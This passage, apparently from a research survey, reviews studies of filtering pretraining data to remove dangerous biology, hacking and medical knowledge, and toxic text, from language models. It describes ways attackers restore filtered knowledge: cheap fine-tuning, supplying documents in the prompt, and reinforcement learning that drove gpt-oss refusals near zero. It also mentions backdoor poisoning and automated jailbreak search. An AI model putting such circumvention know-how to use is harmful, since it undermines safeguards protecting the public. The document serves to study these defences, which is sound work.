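O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. The strong filter used only the blocklist in both pretraining and midtraining. The weak filter used the blocklist in pretraining and both filtering stages in midtraining.

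The biology part of WMDP is an imperfect measure of lost knowledge, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore had three other language models choose answers after seeing only the options, and removed the 405 questions that all three got right. They also ran a cloze test, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other options, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice.

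| Model | Dual-use biology, multiple choice | Dual-use biology, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the cloze test, but scored 9 or 10 points above chance on multiple choice, so "near chance" describes only the cloze result. Some of that margin may come from general skill at multiple-choice questions, which would still help after the questions that are easiest to game are removed. Some may also come from real knowledge, pieced together from ordinary biology.

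Lack of practice with the question format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. When the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 extra multiple-choice documents screened with the blocklist, both gained about 2 points and the gap stayed the same.

Filtering did little harm to general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Scores on that test also rose by 8 to 10 points after the extra multiple-choice training, so the gain is probably not a benefit of filtering.

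These models are weak by current standards. The unfiltered one answered just over a third of the cloze questions correctly, so there was little knowledge for the filter to remove. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full multiple-choice test.

They also tried teaching models false information about the subject. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dual-use papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and added the results to midtraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores on dual-use biology. The researchers suspect that biology vocabulary, even in false text, helped the models guess.

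### Further training, and text in the prompt

Filtering is most useful for an open-weight model if the missing knowledge is hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues tested how hard it is by fine-tuning their models on the dual-use papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when the subject comes up.

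The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning better than the models with circuit breaking. Earlier safeguards of that kind had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles weakened circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' scores. This suggests that circuit breaking hides knowledge the model still has, while a filtered model has much more to learn.

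The protection is modest in absolute terms, since the 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of what the model trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more training steps would cost an attacker little, but they expect the text to be the main obstacle. The WMDP questions and collections cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to gather. Nobody has measured how good the text would have to be.

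Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The researchers generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of dual-use papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Because a model can use a passage about a subject missing from its training data, a filtered model with a search tool may regain much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, and models with both protections held up better against several attacks. But no combination of protections withstood fine-tuning followed by a test with the abstracts. O'Brien has since written that he could have been even clearer about the risks this work demonstrated.

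How much the open-book result matters depends on the product. Someone who can find the right paper for the model could also read it themselves. And a company that keeps its parameters private could make use of the result by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

### The 33% in Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They summarise the result as a 33% reduction in performance on harmful questions. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is 2.9 percentage points. The larger figure comes from comparing each score with the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

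$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filtered model's margin above chance was one-third smaller than the unfiltered model's. Measuring from chance is sensible because a model that knows nothing about the subject should still score about 25%, but readers who mistake the result for a one-third fall in accuracy will overestimate the drop. The small margin also makes the estimate less precise. Each score has an uncertainty of 0.4 points, and if these are independent standard errors, the loss is 33% give or take about 6 percentage points.

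By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 42% of the margin on multiple choice and all of it on the cloze test. The comparison is rough because the models, subjects and questions all differ. Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized, and its score of 33.7% before filtering left little room for a decline. Some of that margin may also reflect skill at guessing from the options, which a content filter would not remove.

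Their account is more useful on how to build the classifier. They had no labelled documents, so they made some by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions and a version of it that does not refuse requests answer questions from WMDP. They then compared six methods of telling the two kinds of document apart. The best method, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written criteria and asking it to judge each document, reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole training set.

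The researchers then filtered the text with the small model and had the better classifier check its decisions. Models trained on the filtered text did slightly *better* on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents they had used to compare the classifiers. A high F1 score is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work, and the only convincing test is to train a model on the filtered text.

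They used the small model alone and removed documents that scored above 0.939. This did not significantly harm the trained model's prose, code, mathematics, natural science or general knowledge. They built the filtered training set from a larger pool so that it had as many documents as the unfiltered one. They did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

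All of these filters keep or drop whole documents, although the relevant text may be only a small part of one. If an article about hydroponic farming contains one sentence on foodborne illness, a filter for medical text must either drop the whole article or keep the sentence. A model can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from short quotations in some of the English pages it was trained on.

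Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related field.

Labelling tokens is much harder than labelling documents. The researchers started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 features that respond to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule extends the label to whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", rather than just the last word.

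This labelling method was too slow for a whole training set, so they used the labels to train a classifier with 224 million parameters. The classifier combines a network that processes text forwards with another that processes it backwards, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security depending on the words before and after it.

They then tried two ways of filtering the tokens it flagged. With loss masking, the model still reads a flagged token as context, but its prediction of that token doesn't count. If $k_t$ is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others, training minimises

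$$\sum_t k_t \,\big[-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\big]$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. With removal, the software also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medical words because it uses them to predict the words that follow. Removal prevents this and leaves holes in the text.

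The researchers compared token and document filters at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When both methods worsened a model's predictions of medical text by the same amount, token filtering worsened its predictions of biology text less than document filtering did.

The largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their answers to everyday health questions were often nonsense. For example, one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Claude Sonnet 4, which graded the answers, marked an unfiltered model's answers correct at least ten times as often as those from models with token filtering. Filtering did not noticeably harm performance in science and other subjects outside biomedicine.

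A model that knows nothing about a subject might also fail to recognise it, and so fail to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. A model trained with token filtering refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered other requests. A model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The researchers think the token-filtered models learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would be enough to refuse a whole subject but not to make finer distinctions, and the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

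### Measuring the loss in compute

A rise in loss on medical text is hard to interpret by itself. Rathi and Radford therefore convert it into compute. They train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot a curve, $L_0(C)$, of their loss on medical text against training compute $C$. If a filtered model with compute $C$ has loss $\ell$, its effective compute $C'$ is the amount that would have given an unfiltered model the same loss, and the slowdown is the ratio of the two:

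$$L_0(C') = \ell, \qquad \text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}$$

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering caused about a 30-fold slowdown, and token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. This means the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is so large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05 power of compute (an exponent chosen for illustration), a 30-fold slowdown means a loss 19% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means one 56% higher. The exact figure is also uncertain. By the usual estimate, the largest model took only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so a 7,000-fold slowdown probably depends on extending the curve below the smallest unfiltered model.

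The trend is more informative than the single figure, because the slowdown grew with the size of the model for both kinds of filter. Suppose that loss on medical text is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for unfiltered models and $bC^{-\beta}$ for filtered ones. Setting the two equal gives

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

Rathi and Radford found that filtered models still got better at medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered models, so $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$ and the slowdown keeps growing with compute. If $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, 100 times as much compute would make the slowdown ten times as large.

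*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. The paper uses the inverse measure, the compute ratio, where 1 means no loss and 0.1 means the filtered model does as well as an unfiltered model that is a tenth of the way through training.

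In one of their smaller experiments, they removed single topics, such as stories about deadlines, from a collection of synthetic children's stories. The filtered model still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on one removed topic, because stories on other topics teach most of the same vocabulary and plots. Filtering lowers a model's performance much more on a subject with its own terms and facts.

Filtering also requires a developer to train a separate model for each group of users who should have different knowledge. To avoid this, Roland and colleagues add small modules to the network, send most of what it learns about each sensitive subject to that subject's module, and switch off the modules that a user should not have. One training run replaced five, with results close to those of filtering. When only part of the sensitive text was labeled, their method removed knowledge of the subject far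 better than filtering did.

Unlabelled or mislabelled text is a serious problem for any filter. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold can make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, both harmful and harmless. This affected larger models less, since they could learn the harmless subjects from what remained, but they still lost some general ability.

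### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Undoing the filter takes far less training than one might expect from the 7,000-fold slowdown. According to Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, the filtered medical models caught up with unfiltered ones after further training on less than 0.2% of the number of tokens used in pretraining. Filtering was still harder to undo than unlearning, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unlearned model needed 13 times fewer tokens to catch up than a model with token removal, but only 1.5 times fewer than one with document filtering.

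Marosi and Antal offer an explanation for why relearning takes so little text. They trained small models on records of chess games but, as in loss masking, left out the training signal for replies to check (an attack on the king). The model gave about half of its probability to illegal moves that ignored the check. Among the legal replies, however, the move it rated most likely matched the real game in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% for chance.

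The model had learned from the rest of the game how to choose a good reply, and mainly lacked the rule that it had to reply at all. Once the researchers restored the training signal, models learned the rule with less than 1% of the tokens they would have needed from scratch, or 3% to 7.5% including a short warm-up on other text. An equally difficult but arbitrary rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the real one. The reduction in tokens was therefore largely specific to the missing skill, and it grew as models improved on everything else.

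A model trained without text on a dangerous subject may be in a similar position if it has already learned most of what the subject requires from ordinary biology and chemistry. Chess is much simpler than science, but the researchers found the same pattern when they removed most text about one programming language from a 7-billion-parameter model's training set.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are easier to retrain. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, the share of pretraining tokens needed to catch up fell as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues removed virus proteins from the training data of protein sequence models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and the share needed for recovery rose with size. Differences in the amount of pretraining may partly explain the conflict. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, so the share could fall even if the number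 of tokens needed rose, while every protein model trained on the same amount of data. Both sets of models needed little retraining overall, and restoring even the largest protein model cost only about $80.

Precise filtering might also make relearning easier. The *DETER* method adds a step during pretraining to suppress a model's ability in a subject. *DETER* (2026) reports that suppressing only the medical tokens damaged models' biology ability less than suppressing whole medical documents, but left the models easier to retrain in medicine. Errors in the token labels may account for some of this.

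### Why the results differ from those of quality filters

These findings seem to conflict with those on quality filters. DCLM-Baseline discards about 98% of its source web text, and Mohri and colleagues found that the benefit of such filtering disappears once a model has enough compute. The content filters here discard far less. In one experiment by Roland and colleagues, each sensitive subject made up only about 0.25% of the training text. Yet the effect of these filters on the chosen subject grows with compute.

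Both results could arise because a larger model with more training learns more from the same text. It can learn something from the poor pages that a quality filter would discard, so discarding them becomes a mistake. It can also learn more from a few specialised pages about a hazardous subject, so a model trained without those pages misses more. In the protein experiments, the gap grew because filtered models improved more slowly than unfiltered ones.

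After a quality filter, the remaining pages still cover most common subjects, and one clear explanation can replace ten bad ones. A good content filter removes even the clear explanations of the subject it targets. This barely changes average loss, because such a subject makes up so little of the test text.

Filtering out dangerous knowledge only works if the filter removes nearly all the relevant documents. Suppose it misses 2% of them, as the blocklist did in tests, and the misses are random. A fact in 100 documents would remain in about two, too few for most models to learn it reliably. A fact in 10,000 documents would remain in about 200, which could be enough. Content filters should therefore work best on specialised knowledge that few pages contain, although a capable enough model might learn even that from the pages the filter misses.

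## Whether narrow filtering still works in the most capable models

The evidence that content filters work comes mostly from small models, with 7 billion parameters or fewer. A far more capable model might learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses or work it out from related text, and it can also search the web.

### Anthropic's doubts and O'Brien's reply

Anthropic decided that filtering was not the right way to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, explained that removing only text directly about these weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. He granted that the idea is appealing, because a model that knew little about such weapons would not be useful for building them, even if someone wrote a clever prompt or stole its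 parameters.

Wei thought more research could improve on this. But he expected that a filter strong enough to make a model truly unhelpful would have to remove much of ordinary biology and chemistry, making the model much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less reliable as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that monitor conversations.

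Wei gave no figures, and his account may not conflict with Anthropic's published experiment. Chen and colleagues reported a 33% reduction, but this was a fall of only 2.9 percentage points in accuracy, which could fairly be called small.

Kyle O'Brien, whose own filtering experiments had gone well, replied that outsiders needed more evidence before changing their minds. He asked how thorough Anthropic's filter was, how much harmless knowledge it had removed and whether the company had replaced the removed text with safe text from neighbouring fields. In his own project, adding general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He also asked whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

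He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or required a model to carry out tasks. This matters because O'Brien and Wei may be using different standards. O'Brien tested factual knowledge, while Wei's standard is whether a model can help someone produce a weapon, even when it has tools. A filter could meet O'Brien's standard and still fail Wei's. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous abilities may also require working with images or using tools.

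O'Brien also suggested a way to reduce the harm filtering does to science. A developer could pretrain a model on filtered text for nearly everyone to use, then train a copy further on the removed text for registered biologists. This could work if few people need the specialised knowledge, but the biologists' copy would still need protection from theft and misuse.

### OpenAI's negative results

O'Brien has said that his findings and those of Chen and colleagues are hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. He probably meant the results for gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

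OpenAI filtered the model's pretraining text for harmful material, especially on biosecurity, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It did not make the same reduction for another of its models, o4-mini. The two models did about equally well on general tests, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to be better at biology. But after they trained both models not to refuse, the two did about equally well on biology too.

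This is weak evidence against filtering, partly because the models differ in other ways. Halving the text on a subject is also much milder than removing it. In the results from Kandpal and colleagues for BLOOM-176B, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. At that rate, halving the number of documents would lower accuracy by only

$$10 \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 3 \text{ percentage points}$$

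A difference that small would be easy to miss between two different models. But the comparison suggests that removing only some of the text on a subject is not enough.

### Documents the filter misses

A filter that misses a fixed share of the relevant documents may become less effective as developers train on more text. Suppose that a model learns a fact after training on $n$ documents that state it, and that $N$ documents in the unfiltered corpus do so. The filter keeps the model from learning the fact only if the share of these documents that it misses, $\mu$, satisfies

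$$\mu < \frac{n}{N}$$

If a model needs 100 documents to learn a fact and the corpus has 5,000 documents containing it, the filter can miss up to 2% of them. A corpus ten times as large would have about 50,000 such documents, and the limit would fall to 0.2%. If a more capable model needed only 50 documents to learn the fact, the limit in that larger corpus would be 0.1%.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument, citing the finding by Souly and colleagues that about the same number of planted documents was enough to create a backdoor at every model size they tested. The comparison is loose, because a backdoor is one simple rule and a technical subject consists of many facts. But a classifier that is accurate enough for a small model may not be accurate enough for a large one.

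Shilov and colleagues tested how much missed documents weaken filtering. They trained models with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to keep the models from learning Spanish. Filtering quickly became less effective when it missed even a small share of the Spanish stories.

They also tested an alternative, similar to the removable modules that Roland and colleagues use, that reserves about 3% of the network's internal units for the unwanted subject, in this case Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish can change only the reserved units. Training on text labelled as English switches those units off, so the model learns to work without them. Text without a reliable label trains the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved units' parameters to zero, which deletes most of what the model learned about Spanish.

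This works better than filtering when labels are missing because the network gets used to handling Spanish in the reserved units. Even unlabelled Spanish stories then mostly change those units, so the developer later deletes much of what the model learned from them. In one run, the labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, but the finished model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of these numbers leakage:

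$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because a model learns normally from any text the filter misses. With removable units, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The researchers then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, the model with removable units was worse at predicting biology text than models trained on filtered text. With this method, the model learned general knowledge about 5% more slowly. These models are very small, and biology made up nearly 4% of the text, probably far more than the share of dangerous material in a real corpus. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable as filtering when a user puts the missing information in the prompt.

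### Inference from the text that remains

A model may still learn some of a subject from related text, even if a filter removes every document about that subject. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues compared a filter that removed only biology articles with one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model trained with the broader filter was worse at biology, so the other model must have learned some biology from the related articles. But the broader filter also did more damage to the model's knowledge of those related subjects. This is a small-scale version of the trade-off Wei described.

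Models can also combine clues from separate documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. None of the training documents identified the city, but a model could afterwards say it was Paris and use this to answer other questions. The ability was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to infer something complex.

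Inferring one city from a list of distances is much easier than working out a laboratory method from general biology. The people who first developed dangerous technologies had no text explaining how, but they could run experiments. Some practical skills are hard for a model to learn even with relevant training. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to find errors in laboratory protocols, and it still did worse than human experts, although newer models are much more capable.

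This protection could disappear quickly as models improve. Suppose a task depends on 20 missing details, and a model has to infer all of them correctly. If it gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it succeeds in about 12% of attempts ($0.9^{20}$). At 99%, it succeeds in about 82%. A filter might therefore seem to work well for several generations of models and then fail within one or two.

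### Search tools and supplied documents

A model that can look up the missing information doesn't need to infer it. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down this danger because a person with a search tool could search without the model's help.

In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that he had thought too much in terms of the chatbots of the time. He can write code himself, but still finds it very helpful to have AI agents run his experiments around the clock. Similarly, someone who can find and read the relevant scientific papers might still benefit greatly from an agent that can read them and plan the work.

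O'Brien now argues that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because an attacker can supply the missing text in a prompt or train the model on it. He expects aggressive filtering to help for a while but not to keep working as models become more capable. He wants developers to invest in ways to stop a model from relearning a dangerous subject or reasoning about it from supplied text. He stands by the finding that filtering can prevent a model from learning a subject in pretraining, but he thinks this gives less protection than his earlier work implied.

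A company that runs its own model can monitor what the model looks up, and a monitor that can stop the model from using dangerous search results could presumably also stop it from using dangerous knowledge it already has. Rathi and Radford think a filter would still make monitoring easier, because a capable model without the knowledge would have to reason about the problem at length, which would give the monitor more text to check. Monitoring doesn't help once someone has stolen the model's parameters or its developer has published them.

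### Later training

An attacker with access to the parameters can also try to put the knowledge back. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text this took:

| How the model lost its knowledge of biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filter for biology articles | 85 million |
| Filter for biology and related articles | 92 million |
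| Removable units | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the filtered models had to train on well over half that amount again. This result is reassuring, but it may not hold for larger models. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, relearning a missing rule became relatively easier as models got better at everything else.

Wallace and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with a much more capable model, gpt-oss, if they could not build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on further training. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained it to solve biology problems with a web browser.

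The model's scores rose on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become better at biology. It still scored lower than OpenAI's o3 on three of the four internal tests. But the researchers did not give the same training to an unfiltered version of gpt-oss, so the experiment cannot show how much the filter slowed the attack. They suggest that if halving the biology text made little difference in their comparison with o4-mini, an attacker may not gain much by adding it back.

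### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a rare comparison, on hacking, between filtered and unfiltered versions of a highly capable model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of the company's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training.

According to Maier (2026), Moonshot found that *Kimi K3.1 Pro* got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in midtraining and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed this material from both stages before the open release but kept general coding tasks.

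Moonshot tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Maier explains that the model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and then had up to three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

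| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The version trained with the security material gained 57 points over Kimi K3, and removing that material took away only about a sixth of the gain. Removing it also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker could make up for this by trying more often. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released model would need only four or five attempts, instead of three, to solve 90.5% of the tasks. The real number is probably higher, because some tasks are much harder than others.

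The released Kimi model solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, and O'Brien considers the results weak, although Reuters' headline, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), emphasises the reduction in hacking ability.

General coding skill probably explains much of what remained. To exploit a flaw, a model has to understand unfamiliar code, predict how it will behave and write a program that does something precise. It needs the same skills to fix ordinary bugs. A developer can remove lessons on hacking, but removing these skills too would make the model worse at the work most customers want from it. Dangerous biology may be easier to remove without harming other abilities, to the extent that it depends on specialised facts that few other tasks require.

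The effect may also have been small partly because the filtering came late. Moonshot removed material from midtraining and reinforcement learning, so the model probably kept what it had learned about security in pretraining. The comparison is good evidence that removing a skill's most obvious training material late in development can leave most of the skill intact. It doesn't show how well a filter would work if applied from the start of training.

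### Whether the effect keeps growing with scale

These doubts are consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. As their filtered models grew, they fell further behind unfiltered ones but still improved at medicine, and whether a filtered model is dangerous depends on what it can do rather than on how far it trails.

A filter with a growing effect could therefore still delay a dangerous ability without preventing it. Suppose that unfiltered models reach some dangerous level of ability with compute $C$, and that filtering causes a slowdown of $S$ at that level. Filtered models then reach it with compute $S \times C$. If the compute that developers use grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the filter delays the ability by

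$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\log S}{\log g}$$

At an illustrative growth rate of tenfold per year, a 30-fold slowdown gives a delay of about 1.5 years, and a 7,000-fold slowdown gives about 3.8 years. Rathi and Radford measured these slowdowns on medical text, and the slowdown for a dangerous practical ability could be very different.

The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few they find with a search tool. Filtering would then become more effective with scale up to a point and less effective beyond it.

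Good labels may also be harder to get for the most capable models. Rathi and Radford labelled their text with help from Claude models, which were far more capable than the models they trained. A company building the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to help label its text. The problem may be manageable, since recognising that a text is about a subject is easier than mastering the subject. But it would be harder to recognise harmless-looking text that helps a model develop a dangerous ability.

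Testing these possibilities would require filtered and unfiltered versions of much larger models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier, about 400 times as many as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. It uses only some of its parameters for each token. Rathi and Radford call for experiments with more than 7 billion parameters. O'Brien has written that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study how filtering changes with scale but lacked the compute, and that they hoped to start in 2026. He added that he would be delighted if Anthropic published any such research.

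## Removing toxic text and discussion of AI

Developers also filter training text to change how a model behaves. They usually remove toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenity, and a few researchers have tried removing discussion of AI. A model that has read few insults can still write one, whereas it couldn't explain how to grow a pathogen it had never read about. It may also be worse at recognising insults.

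### Toxicity filters and quality filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues ran the largest early test in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text from C4 and the Pile, a mix of 22 sources that include books, code and research papers. They scored documents for toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, and removed those above a chosen score.

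Models trained on more strictly filtered data wrote less toxic text, but they were also worse at identifying toxic text and at answering ordinary questions. Removing the most toxic 24% of C4 lowered the average score on question answering by 2.0%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%. Removing only 2% did no harm on average.

Longpre and colleagues note that some of this loss may come from having less text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a filter that removed the *least* toxic 8% raised the average score by 1.7%. It also produced the models best at identifying toxic text.

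Quality filters had nearly the opposite effect. Dropping the 9% of C4 with the worst quality scores improved question answering by 2.5%, and a filter that dropped more than half of the text still gave a small gain. The same filters made the models more likely to write toxic text. One reason is that good writing is often rude or explicit. Books scored well for quality but contained more profanity and sex than the Pile's other sources. Leaving them out reduced toxic output by 6.2% and question-answering scores by 2.7%. This doesn't fully explain the effect, though, because removing the *highest*-quality text from C4 also increased toxic output.

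Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found a more direct reason, which is that quality filters can raise the proportion of toxic sentences. They ran seven common filters on samples of Common Crawl without training any models. A quality classifier that used pages linked from Reddit as its reference set kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that toxicity filters had flagged. One that used Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and 91% of the flagged ones.

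### Which people the filters remove

The main purpose of that study was to find out whose names disappear along with the toxic text. Stranisci and Hardmeier matched names in about 100,000 web pages per sample to Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that three of the filters removed:

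| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist of offensive words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma dataset | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier based on Reddit links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Under each of the five toxicity filters, one of the two groups of women lost the largest share of its mentions. The quality filters removed more mentions of men. Pornography accounts for part of the gap under the toxicity filters, since pornographic actor was the occupation they removed most often among Western women. Many developers would want to remove that text, but removing it still changes which women appear in a model's training data.

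The differences are small in absolute terms, and nobody has measured whether they change a model's behaviour. The filters also often flagged different sentences as toxic, which may matter more to developers. The classifier used for the Pile flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A finding about one toxicity filter may therefore not apply to another.

### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

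Most users never talk to a model fresh from pretraining, so its toxicity matters less than the finished assistant's. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether including some toxic text in pretraining makes later correction work better. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed set of about 20 billion tokens from C4, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training text.

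As expected, more 4chan text generally made the uncorrected models more toxic. The average toxicity of their replies to one set of prompts rose from 41 out of 100 with no 4chan text to 50 with 10% 4chan text.

The researchers then applied steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They first found directions in that activity that distinguish toxic from harmless text, then pushed the model away from the toxic end. This works badly if the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for something else. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

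$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along some unrelated concept. In a toy model, a concept's entanglement fell as the training data included more examples of it. A model trained on very little toxic text may therefore have no direction that reduces toxicity without also affecting unrelated concepts.

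The results in the larger models fit this idea. With weak steering, the toxicity score was 36 for the model trained only on C4 and 16 for the one trained with 10% 4chan text. Stronger steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fair comparison requires models with similar loss. When both had a loss of about 2.9 nats, the C4 model scored 20 and the 4chan model scored 8. Steered models trained with more than 10% 4chan text were more toxic than the 10% model, but still less toxic than the C4 model.

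The benefit depended on the method of correction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, brought the score to 39 without 4chan text and 27 with 10% 4chan text. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations brought it to 39 and 38, which are almost the same. Li and colleagues also tested an automated attack that searches for prompts that elicit harmful replies. It succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts with the strongly steered C4 model and 38.5% with the strongly steered 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

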